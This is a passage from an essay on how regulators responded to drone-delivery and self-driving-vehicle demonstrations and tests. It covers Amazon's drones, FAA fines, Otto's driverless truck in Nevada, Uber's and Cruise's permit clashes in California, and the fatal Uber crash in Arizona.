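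The film showed that a drone could carry a box to a garden at least once, but viewers did not know how many attempts Amazon had made. It did not demonstrate the redundancy and reliability needed to be sure that "this thing can't land on somebody's head", which Bezos told the interviewer, Charlie Rose, was the hardest part. His guess of four or five years turned out to be much too short.

### What Amazon delivered

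In July 2014 Amazon asked the FAA for permission to test outdoors near Seattle. In December, still waiting, it wrote to the agency that it was already testing in other countries and would move more of the work abroad, Fortune (2014) reported. The FAA approved a prototype in March 2015, but by then Amazon considered it obsolete, according to PBS. A second approval followed in April.

Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in December 2016, three years after the broadcast, in a trial near Cambridge, England, that began with two customers. It still had no public service at the end of 2018, when Bezos's five years ran out. In June 2019 a senior executive unveiled a new drone and said deliveries would start within months. The FAA certified Amazon as an air carrier in August 2020, but History of Information's *Amazon.com and UPS Envision Eventually Delivering Packages Via Drones* notes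 that the service had still not begun that September. In 2021 a test drone crashed in Oregon and started a brush fire.

Amazon began regular deliveries in December 2022 in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas, nine years after the interview. It had hoped to make 10,000 deliveries in 2023 but had made about 100 by May. In 2024 it closed the Lockeford site and opened one in Tolleson, Arizona. The FAA also allowed Amazon that year to fly its drones beyond the operator's sight, using an onboard system to detect and avoid obstacles.

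The service grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, an article on Amazon's own website, reports 11 American sites in seven states, thousands of deliveries a day, and hundreds of thousands of packages so far that year. Amazon had also opened a site in Darlington, England, and planned to expand from roughly 80 American cities and towns to nearly 500 by the end of 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, recalls Bezos saying that drone delivery was at least four or five years away, a more cautious forecast than the one in the transcript.

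| | Bezos, December 2013 | Amazon, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of service | Perhaps four or five years | Nine years |
| Time to deliver | Half an hour | As little as 30 minutes, mostly about 60 |
| Maximum weight | 5 lb | 5 lb |
| Area served from one site | 10-mile radius, or about 314 square miles | About 175 square miles |
| Share of items light enough | 86% of items Amazon delivers | More than 60% of items customers buy most often |

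The two percentages in the last row measure different things, so the gap between them may mean little. Overall, the description of the product was largely accurate, but the date was wrong.

The delay was due partly to regulation and partly to the problem Bezos had named. In January 2025 Amazon stopped all drone deliveries for about two months after two drones crashed in rain at its test site. That October two drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, one after the other. In November a drone cut an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and in February 2026 another hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas.

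A few crashes in hundreds of thousands of deliveries is a low rate, but a large service would still have crashes regularly. If one delivery in 40,000 ended in a crash, the 100 deliveries that Amazon had made by May 2023 would almost certainly have included none, but a service making 3,000 deliveries a day would have a crash about every two weeks. The crane is a reason to be cautious about this calculation, which treats each flight as independent, because drones that run the same software can all miss the same obstacle.

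### What the two films did to the rules

American rules for commercial drones changed a great deal between 2012 and 2016, but the dates don't support giving Pirker and Amazon much of the credit.

Most of the rulemaking process was under way before either the fined flight or Amazon's preview was in the news. Marshall traces the small-drone rule to the FAA's 2007 notice, which grounded commercial operators and caused an outcry. The FAA set up a committee in 2008 to draft recommendations, received them in April 2009, and began its internal work on the rule in 2011. In February 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to finish the rule and allowed it to exempt individual operators in the meantime. The 2015 date Bezos gave was Congress's target for bringing drones into the national airspace.

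The FAA granted the first exemptions to film-makers in September 2014 and had granted more than 1,500 by the time Marshall's essay was published. They covered aerial photography, farming, construction and many other uses. The FAA proposed its rule in February 2015 and issued the final version, known as Part 107, in June 2016. Part 107 lets someone who passes a written test fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for business, generally by day, below 400 feet and within sight. It replaced case-by-case permission for most ordinary commercial work.

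The exemptions and the final rule might have come even later without the embarrassment of the Pirker ruling in March 2014, but the evidence for that is little more than the order of events. Blanchard and Speros (2014), in *Holding Pattern*, thought at the time that the ruling might compel the FAA to speed up, and the first exemptions came six months later. They still came two and a half years after Congress had authorised them, and the final rule missed Congress's deadline. Marshall's history of the rule mentions neither Pirker nor Amazon.

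The case that Amazon influenced the 2016 rule is weaker. The proposed rule required pilots to keep the drone in view with unaided vision and not to fly it over people, which, as Fortune (2015) pointed out, seemed to rule out Amazon's plan. Amazon responded that it was ready to deploy "where we have the regulatory support we need", as Morris (2015) reports in *Where can Amazon legally fly its drones?*. The final rule kept the requirement to fly within sight, so if the broadcast was meant to shape the rule, it failed on the point Amazon cared about most. Uber, in the same years, launched first and sought permission afterwards. Amazon could not mobilise customers as Uber did, because nobody had yet received a package by drone, and it faced a single regulator that controlled all the airspace.

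Large-scale drone delivery needs a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, and that rule has taken much longer. Amazon's current service relies on permissions specific to the company. Congress ordered a general rule in 2024 and gave the FAA four months to propose one. The FAA published its proposal, called Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and was still not out on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. One disputed provision would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened comments on it in January. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's plans for avoiding collisions.

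By then Amazon was making thousands of deliveries a day, and its operations may well have influenced the proposal. That influence would have come from the working service rather than from a film shown twelve years earlier.

### SkyPan

In October 2015 the FAA proposed to fine SkyPan International, an aerial photography company in Chicago, $1.9 million for 65 unauthorised flights over New York and Chicago. The proposed fine was much larger than Pirker's and the largest the FAA had proposed against a drone operator. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAA Proposes Record $1.9 Million Civil Penalty Against UAS Operator SkyPan International*, the flights took place between March 2012 and December 2014, and the charges included careless or reckless operation. Forty-three of the flights were in New York's most tightly controlled airspace.

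The FAA had not yet issued its small-drone rule, so it applied its general rules for aircraft. The board's decision in Pirker's case had made this approach much easier to defend. According to AVweb's *Drone Operator Fined $1.9 Million*, SkyPan replied that in 27 years it had always complied with the FAA's "published" regulations. That is close to Schulman's argument, which was weaker after November 2014. Industry groups responded by urging the FAA to finish its small-drone rule.

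SkyPan settled in January 2017 for $200,000, as Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Settles Drone Enforcement Cases for $200,000* (2017) reports. It agreed to pay another $150,000 if it broke the rules within a year, and $150,000 more if it broke the settlement's terms.

Pirker and SkyPan each paid about a tenth of what the FAA had first demanded. For SkyPan, the amount fell from about $29,000 a flight to about $3,100. A company that charged its clients more than $3,100 a flight could have made a profit even if it was certain to be caught, leaving aside legal bills. A rival who saw only the headline figure of $1.9 million would have overestimated the penalty nearly tenfold. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the headline figure may still have deterred operators who never learned of the settlement.

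The penalties were also slow. Pirker's case took more than three years from flight to settlement, and SkyPan's took two years from its last alleged flight. Williams had called enforcement "a last resort", but FAA investigators must now refer a case for legal action when a drone flight endangers the public, breaks airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. Autonomy Global's *Hammer and Nails* describes this policy. In April 2026 the FAA (2026) added a procedure for prompt settlements. It conceded that its ordinary process, in which managers and then lawyers review each investigator's report, delays enforcement against drone operators.

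## Otto's driverless truck in Nevada

In May 2016 the start-up Otto filmed its driverless truck in Nevada, ignoring the state's rules for self-driving vehicles. Unlike the FAA, which spent three years establishing that one of its rules covered Pirker's drone, Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had rules written specifically for the technology, but it had no way to punish a company that ignored them.

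Former Google engineers had founded Otto in San Francisco that January to develop a kit that would let ordinary trucks drive themselves. Its film showed an 18-wheeler on Interstate 80, outside Reno, with nobody at the wheel. CDLLife, a news site for truckers, lists what Nevada required for such a test:

- a special permit
- proof of 10,000 miles of earlier testing
- a $5 million bond
- two qualified drivers, one in the driver's seat and one beside them
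- red licence plates, so that people could recognise the vehicle

The DMV warned Otto beforehand that the drive would break these rules. Afterwards one official called the drive "illegal" and threatened to shut down the department's whole self-driving programme, which would mostly have hurt the companies that had followed its process. One of them was the truck maker Daimler, which had obtained a Nevada licence to test a self-driving truck a year earlier, as Fortune's *Daimler’s self-drive trucks are going to be tested in Nevada* (2015) reports.

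According to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car partner skirted state rules to get noticed*, Otto decided that a month of licensing, modifications and testing would take too long. CDLLife adds that the company feared losing its chance to be first in the market. The month is plausible, since one truck driving eight hours a day at 55 mph would need 23 days to cover the required 10,000 miles. If the truck had covered those miles without a fault, the rule of three would have put its failure rate below about one in 3,300 miles, with 95% confidence. By skipping the rule, Otto gave up the chance to gather this evidence of reliability, which its film of one drive could not provide.

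### The engineer in the back

Otto argued that the drive did not test full autonomy, because an engineer in the back of the cab was monitoring the truck. This argument relied on the wording of Nevada law, which in 2016 defined autonomous technology as technology able to drive a vehicle "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) shows that passage as struck-out text.

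But that definition depended on what the technology could do, regardless of what the engineer was doing. If the truck would have kept driving had the engineer looked away, it was autonomous. The law then required a human operator to sit where they could take the controls immediately, which a person in the back could not do.

Two law professors also doubted the defence in *How Otto defied Nevada and scored a $680 million payout from Uber*, an extract from Backchannel magazine's investigation reprinted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Ryan Calo questioned whether someone outside the driver's seat counts as monitoring the truck, given that other companies put someone behind the wheel. Bryant Walker Smith asked which law would apply if the self-driving law did not. He thought the highway patrol could readily conclude that a big truck with nobody at the wheel was being driven recklessly.

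The defence was also hard to reconcile with the film. If the truck needed an engineer to watch it, Otto had shown only that it could run with nobody in the front seat, which is much less than not needing a driver. Some of the audience did not notice the engineer. Michalsky's Las Vegas Sun article, *Driverless trucks tested in Nevada*, described a test run "with no one on board".

### Why nothing followed

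Nevada's rules carried no penalty for companies that operated without permission. Terri Albertson, the DMV's director, confirmed this ten months after the drive, according to the *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2017). She wanted to be able to penalise such companies and told the committee, "Currently we do not." The DMV also had no permit to revoke, because Otto had never obtained one for the drive.

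Otto's co-founder Anthony Levandowski had helped shape these rules when he worked at Google, but neither Engadget nor CDLLife reports that he had anything to do with the missing penalty. Bruce Breslow, who ran the DMV in 2011, told the same committee that Toyota, Ford, General Motors, Audi, two universities and the federal road-safety regulator had also helped create the framework. Nevada was the first state to attempt one, and the drafters may not have expected a company to ignore it.

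The DMV had no penalty to impose, so its inaction doesn't show how willing it was to enforce its rules. The state's inaction may show slightly more, because if Walker Smith was right about reckless driving, the police had a means of enforcement, yet Otto faced no consequences.

The committee also heard from Cory Hunt, of the Nevada governor's economic development office, about a warning that worked. Comma.ai, another start-up, planned to sell a $1,000 kit that gave an Acura some self-driving abilities. Hunt said the federal regulator and California's DMV sent the company questions and threatened it with penalties and an injunction if it did not reply. The company left the business the next day. Hunt was arguing that federal powers made a lighter state law safe, so he had a reason to choose this example, and a company selling kits to the public had more to fear than one making a film. Even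 so, both Otto and comma.ai received official warnings, and only comma.ai, which was threatened with penalties, stopped.

### What Uber paid, and for what

Uber bought Otto in August 2016, and many reports linked the purchase to the film. Most gave the price as $680 million, a figure that came from Fortune's *Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016) or similar reports. In that coverage, Lior Ron, another Otto co-founder, described a deal in shares worth 1% of Uber, including payments that depended on later results.

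The real price was lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap*, which draws on court documents from a lawsuit that Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, brought against Uber in February 2017. An Uber executive testified that the company had paid $100,000 in cash, apparently to each employee, and promised about 12 million shares if Otto's staff met certain milestones. Those shares were 0.8% of Uber, worth about $566 million at its 2016 valuation. Levandowski was due 5.31 million of them, but none had vested when Uber fired him in May 2017. The remaining 6.69 million were worth about $221 million at the $33 a share that a new investor was then offering. IEEE Spectrum expected the final total to be even lower because other Otto staff had left.

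In the lawsuit, Waymo alleged that Levandowski had taken 14,000 confidential files, and it argued that such a high price for a company with no marketable product showed that Uber was buying stolen secrets. Uber replied that it had paid for talent, in shares that staff had yet to earn. The terms of the deal came from sworn testimony, so they are better evidence than either side's argument about them.

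The film cannot have started the deal, because talks began months before its release. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, testified that the first discussions about bringing Levandowski over from Google took place around December 2015, according to Corporate Counsel's *Was Uber's Deal With Otto Out of the Ordinary* (2018). By February 2016 Uber was negotiating to buy Otto. Gizmodo reports that Kalanick rode in one of its trucks at about that time and was glad to have a safety driver on board. So he had seen that the truck still needed a person three months before the film showed the public an empty driver's seat.

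The film may still have raised the price or led Uber to buy sooner, for instance by making Otto more attractive to another bidder. It may also have helped Otto hire. The testimony doesn't establish whether it had any of these effects. CDLLife and Engadget both correctly place the sale a few months after the film, but Engadget also concludes that the gamble "paid off". The dates make it doubtful that the film accounts for most of the money from the sale.

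Otto later filed paperwork with Nevada officials. Compton's *The Uber Bombshell About to Drop* lists a February 2017 public-records request in Nevada among the steps that led to Waymo's lawsuit. The request turned up a filing about technology that Otto and Uber had built in-house, and Waymo used the filing against them. Complying with a disclosure rule can therefore harm a company more than breaking it, if a competitor reads the files.

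### Two accounts in California

In August 2016, shortly after the sale, Otto took reporters and photographers on short drives in San Francisco. A licensed driver sat behind the wheel and told them that the truck drove itself some of the time. But Otto told the state's DMV and highway patrol that the trucks could not drive themselves in California, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Otto’s robot trucks face questions about legality in California*.

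Otto had a strong reason to give officials that answer. California barred tests of self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds on public roads, and a large truck typically weighs 15,000 pounds or more without its trailer. Otto therefore had no permit to apply for, and if its trucks were autonomous, every test on the state's public roads was illegal.

Consumer Watchdog's *Otto’s California Truck Testing May Depend on Whether Drivers Keep a Foot* quotes an email in which Levandowski explained the system to the DMV. He wrote that the truck would operate only while the driver's foot was pressing the accelerator, and that the system would slow the truck and correct its steering to prevent collisions. He called this a "collision-avoidance system" and asked the DMV to confirm that it was allowed.

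Both accounts could be roughly true if Otto switched off some features in California and a driver with a foot on the pedal loosely said that the truck was driving itself. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group hostile to self-driving vehicles, produced a document that is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In it, Otto's software quality manager wrote that test drivers on California roads pressed a button "to engage the self-driving system".

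California's officials mostly relied on what Otto told them. They met the company in February 2017 and inspected its site in June. In between, a DMV spokeswoman repeated Otto's description to the trade publication Hard Working Trucks and concluded that such a truck "wouldn't be autonomous under California law", according to CCJ's *Uber fires star engineer, tells California it’s not violating autonomous driving laws*. It was also unclear whether the state could have punished Otto if it had decided otherwise.

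Otto described its technology very differently in Colorado, where the law allowed more. In October 2016 one of its trucks carried beer 120 miles along a motorway there, and the company wrote that its driver had spent the whole journey in the sleeper berth. Otto had been in touch with state officials beforehand. The drive was longer than the Nevada demonstration and raised fewer legal problems, but 120 miles without incident is still weak evidence of reliability.

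### The 2017 act

In 2017, Nevada's legislature passed Assembly Bill 69, which allows the DMV to fine anyone up to $2,500 for breaking the state's self-driving law or regulations. The act makes it a crime to knowingly falsify a document for the department. Hunt told the committee that the DMV could also revoke the registration of a vehicle that a company had wrongly certified.

The maximum fine of $2,500 is tiny compared with what the film could have been worth. If the film added a tenth of 1% to the $221 million that Otto's staff might have received, that would be $221,000, or about 88 times the fine. Even if the DMV had managed to fine Otto separately for the missing permit, test miles, bond, second driver and plates, the total would have been $12,500. Losing a registration would matter more to a company that wanted to keep driving, but Otto would already have had its film.

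The same act took powers away from the DMV. Until 2017 the law required the DMV to set minimum safety standards for self-driving vehicles and to restrict tests to particular areas. The act removed both duties and barred the DMV from adding requirements of its own. The DMV may now require the maker of a vehicle or its driving system to self-certify that it complies. The act kept the requirement for $5 million in insurance or security.

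This change was smaller than it looks. Jude Hurin, a DMV administrator, told the committee that companies had been able to certify vehicles for sale since 2012. The rules for testing were stricter, because each company had to apply to the DMV and explain its safety systems. Eight companies held licences. More recently, according to Garcia, a company that wanted to test had to submit a registry form and proof of insurance, then report incidents within ten days.

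The act also allows a fully autonomous vehicle on the road with no human inside if it can bring itself to a reasonably safe state, such as a stop, when its driving system fails. Otto's drive with an empty front seat might therefore have been legal a year later, if Otto had been willing to certify that its truck could do this.

Competition for business explains the new law's looser rules much better than Otto's truck, which had embarrassed the DMV. The governor's economic development office had proposed the bill, and its director, Steven Hill, said that the aim was to make Nevada a leader again after other states had overtaken it. Albertson did ask for power over exactly what Otto had done, but she cited California's power to penalise a company there as her model.

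Several committee members were uneasy about relying on companies' assurances about safety. Ellen Spiegel noted that the bill did not require companies to publish safety data and said that, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal, she had little confidence without it. The final act requires companies to report to the DMV any test crash that causes an injury or more than $750 of damage.

### Tesla in Las Vegas

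The act created a separate permit for companies that carry paying passengers in driverless cars, issued by the Nevada Transportation Authority, which oversees passenger transport. Under *NRS 706B.280* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2022), the authority can fine a company up to $100,000 per violation and suspend or revoke its permit, but only if the violation is wilful and endangers the public in a way "unrelated to" the state's self-driving law. On a plain reading, that covers a company that skips its vehicle inspections but not one whose driving software is unsafe, which would still face the DMV's $2,500 penalty.

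The Nevada Transportation Authority has the most leverage before a service starts. According to its *Notice of Application* (2026), Tesla applied in June 2026 to run up to 5,000 cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. An interim order of 27 July allowed it 10. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars had to have human supervision and stay in the Las Vegas Strip corridor, off roads with limits above 45 mph and away from the airport.

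The limit lasted less than a month. On 20 August the authority's commissioners unanimously approved the full 5,000 cars for the first 12 months, five times as many as they allowed Waymo (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). The new order replaced the interim one (Alvarez, *Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis*, 2026). Before carrying passengers under it, Tesla had to show the authority's staff its inspection records, insurance, fares and app. It also still needed the county's separate consent to operate at the airport.

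## Uber and Cruise in California: a regulator that withdraws permission

California's DMV had rules for self-driving vehicles much like Nevada's. It could also act against a company that ignored them, because it controlled the registration every car needs to be on the road. Uber tested this power in December 2016, four months after buying Otto and putting its co-founder Anthony Levandowski in charge of Uber's self-driving work.

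California required a $150 permit to test self-driving cars on public roads, and 20 companies held one. Uber did not apply for one, and on 14 December it began matching some San Francisco riders with self-driving Volvos, each with a driver and an engineer in the front seats. In its launch announcement, Uber wrote that it had looked carefully at the rules and did not think it needed a permit. It praised Pittsburgh, Arizona, Nevada and Florida as "pro technology" and said it hoped California would follow.

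### One week in December

The DMV responded to Uber's launch within hours. Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016) reprints the letter, in which the department's chief lawyer called the service illegal and threatened to seek an injunction. He added that Uber could have launched legally if it had first obtained a permit. Permit holders had to show that they could pay for any damage, train their test drivers, and report every collision and every time they had to switch the technology off for safety.

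The same day, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of the Volvos running a red light. Uber blamed human error, suspended the driver, and said such incidents were why it believed in building self-driving cars. Two months later, The New York Times, citing two employees and internal documents, reported that the cars' mapping software had missed at least six red lights (Morris, 2017, *Uber’s Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*). If the report was right, Uber had cited a failure of its own software as a reason to build self-driving cars.

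Uber knew of another fault before the launch. The head of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition had told the company that on his test ride the car twice turned right across a bike lane in a way that endangers cyclists (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Uber promised to fix the problem and told its drivers to take the wheel for such turns, but the coalition's head received more reports of them on the first day.

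On Friday 16 December Levandowski told reporters that the cars would stay on the road. According to *Uber defies California, keeps self-driving cars rolling* (2016), he said Uber could not "in good conscience" accept rules for an activity it was not engaged in. The state attorney general's office wrote to him that day and repeated the threat of an injunction.

Talks continued until the following Wednesday, 21 December, when the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. The DMV said it had issued the registrations improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles. Uber announced that it had stopped operating the cars, but KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, could not establish whether it had done so before or after the revocation. Uber declined an offer from the DMV's director to help it get a permit, which could take as little as three days, according to The Christian Science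 Monitor's *Uber vs. California*.

### Was a car with a monitor "autonomous"?

California defined an autonomous vehicle as one with technology able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Levandowski argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that Uber's cars could not do this because they needed someone to watch them at all times. He compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that thousands of local drivers used without a permit.

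This was a better argument than Otto's in Nevada, because Uber was at least making a claim about what the technology could do. But it would have left the permit with almost nothing to cover, since a company whose cars needed no monitor would hardly have been testing. Until 2018 California's testing rules applied only to cars with a human operator inside, so the state had plainly written them for cars that still needed one.

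Uber's publicity also counted against it. The company called the cars "self-driving" to riders and wrote that the service would help it improve its technology, and the DMV quoted that sentence as evidence of testing. In the following months, the DMV accepted Otto's private assurance that its trucks could not drive themselves in California. Levandowski complained that the DMV had known for more than a month that Uber's cars were on the streets but objected only after the public launch. He may have had a point, and the most likely explanation is that the launch was much harder to overlook.

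### Why the revocation worked

To get an injunction, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that Uber's reading of the law was wrong. In Portland two years earlier, Uber had moved the city's lawsuit to federal court within a day and kept operating until it had a deal. The DMV could revoke a registration without a judge. To keep disputing the definition, Uber would have had to go to court itself, with its cars parked in the meantime.

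The department's treatment of Uber also mattered to the twenty companies that had accepted the disclosure rules and filed public reports. Waymo, for example, had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010. If Uber had kept its cars on the road without reporting anything, the other companies would have had reason to ask why they were still publishing their failures.

The permit's price and the three-day wait suggest that Uber, unlike Otto, was not trying to save money or time. It probably stood to gain secrecy, or a precedent it could use elsewhere. Levandowski denied that Uber was avoiding accident reports, which he called important for building trust.

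Uber gave in within three months. Fortune (2017) reported that the company received a permit on 8 March 2017 to test two cars, and called this a concession. By then, the cars that California had ordered off the road were carrying passengers in Arizona.

### Arizona's welcome

Uber shipped the cars to Arizona on 22 December, the day after the revocation. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said, "California may not want you, but we do" (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required no special permits or licences (*Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016).

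Uber's relationship with Arizona predated the dispute in California. In August 2015, Governor Ducey issued an order supporting self-driving tests and unveiled it at a joint press conference with Uber, as Harris reports in *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public*. Uber would probably have tested in Arizona anyway, but the revocation made it move sooner and with more cars. By March 2018, about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars were in the state, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*.

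### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

The car was travelling at 45 mph when its system first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system to rely on the human operator, rather than brake hard, when braking could lessen a crash but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own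 emergency braking during tests, because the two radar systems interfered with each other.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed three contributing factors: Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by the Arizona transport department.

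Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

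The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a crash exclude, at 95% confidence, only a crash rate above about one in 24 trips. After 73 uneventful trips, though, the person in the seat strongly expects nothing to happen. The NTSB called this automation complacency and faulted Uber for not planning for it.

Uber later fixed several of these faults, and in its own simulation of the crash with newer software, the car braked in time. It also restored the second operator and limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, changes that were easier to check than the simulation.

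### Would California's rules have prevented it?

None of the NTSB's findings concerns Uber's departure from California, and the evidence does not show that the move caused Herzberg's death. California's permit required trained operators who actively monitored the car. Uber gave its operators three weeks of training and banned phones, so it could have met both requirements on paper. The NTSB's summary of the state's requirements does not include a second operator or working emergency brakes. Uber also held a California permit by the time of the crash, and the same managers could have put a single operator in a car in San Francisco.

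California would have required Uber to report publicly each year how often its drivers took over. In Arizona, the public had to rely on leaks. Fortune (2018) recounts that in March 2017 the news site Recode obtained documents showing that Uber's drivers had to take over very frequently. Public figures might have led someone to intervene, but nobody in Arizona intervened in the year after the leak.

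Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing. Its March 2018 rules required a written statement only for cars with nobody inside, so Uber had nothing to file. According to Korosec (2018), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*, the governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, when the company had already stopped testing in every city. The governor called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put safety first. But when the NTSB reported twenty months later, Arizona had not changed its testing rules, and any other company could still test as Uber had.

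Uber closed its Arizona programme in May 2018 and dismissed 300 test drivers. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez, the backup driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

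### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had the permits that Uber had refused to seek. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed it and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

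Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV said that the video ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full recording at the meeting. The first part shows the car braking for a person whom another driver had knocked into its path, and the next few seconds show a dangerous fault, the car dragging that person. Staged demonstrations have the same weakness, because the company chooses what to show and when to stop.

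The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had intended to play the whole video but had internet trouble in some meetings, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. It did not find that they had set out to deceive. Cruise paid for the investigation, though the report was harsh about its leadership. The evidence about what Cruise put in writing is firmer, because the company later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators.

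On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. The DMV said it acted mainly because the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless operations in every state. It recalled 950 vehicles in November, its chief executive resigned that month, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

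The fines came much later. The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) fined it $1.5 million that September. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine over the false report. The three fines total about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Cruise could have treated the fines alone as a minor expense, but losing its permits stopped the service.

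General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars and might have closed anyway. But after the suspension it never carried passengers in driverless cars again, while Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

### comma.ai

The start-up comma.ai retreated the quickest. In a warning letter of 27 October 2016, NHTSA asked about the safety of the company's $1,000 driving kit and set a deadline of 10 November, with fines of up to $21,000 a day for not answering. The day after the letter, comma.ai's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product in a message from Shenzhen, China, saying that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

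NHTSA had only asked for information, which a company confident in its tests could have supplied. For a small start-up, the expected cost of answering, and of dealing with any later questions, may have been more than the product was worth. A month later comma.ai released its driving software for free, and it went on to sell devices on which buyers could install it. The letter stopped one product, but the technology still reached the road in a form that was harder to regulate.

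### Does firmness only move the testing?

| Case | What the regulator did | How soon | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai, October 2016 | Asked questions, with daily fines for silence | Before any sale | Cancelled the kit the next day, then gave the software away |
| Uber in California, December 2016 | Revoked 16 registrations | 7 days after launch | Moved the cars to Arizona, then took a permit in March |
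| Uber in Arizona, March 2018 | Suspended testing | 8 days after the death | Had already stopped, and closed the programme in May |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Suspended driverless permits | 22 days after the crash | Stopped driverless cars nationwide |

The best evidence that a strict state only moves its problem elsewhere is that Uber loaded its cars onto trucks and sent them to Arizona. Other states were competing for the same business. In March 2017 a Nevada official asked the Nevada Assembly Committee on Transportation to loosen the state's policies, and showed it a chart of rival states' policies.

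But the industry did not leave California. Twenty companies held test permits when the state revoked Uber's registrations. By the following March, 26 companies besides Uber held them, and by January 2019, 62 did. The number of permits is a poor measure of how much testing takes place, since Uber's covered only two cars, but companies evidently still wanted to test there. Some even seem to value a regulator's approval. All six companies testing in Pennsylvania had obtained its voluntary permit by 2019 because, officials told the NTSB, it served as a stamp of approval.

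Firm regulation may instead sort companies by their willingness to report failures. Those that object most have the strongest reason to leave a strict state, so a permissive state may attract a riskier mix of companies than it would if every state had the same rules. Uber fits this account, but Waymo also tested in Arizona, and one company is weak evidence for a general pattern.

Cruise had less to gain than Uber from moving to another state. Its cars ran the same software in every state, and after the suspension its customers and other regulators knew about the fault. It resumed driving in Phoenix before the San Francisco area, but with people at the wheel.

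A company cannot avoid a federal rule by moving to another state. In 2019 the NTSB urged NHTSA to require a safety report from anyone testing self-driving vehicles. The reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held the permit that California required for testing. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving anywhere in the country, and it later fined Cruise for breaking that order.

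## Tesla's self-driving video and what drivers believed

While Uber was refusing to apply for a California test permit in late 2016, Tesla held one, so it had to report to the state's DMV how often its test drivers took over from the software. That filing was useful for judging a video Tesla had released that October.

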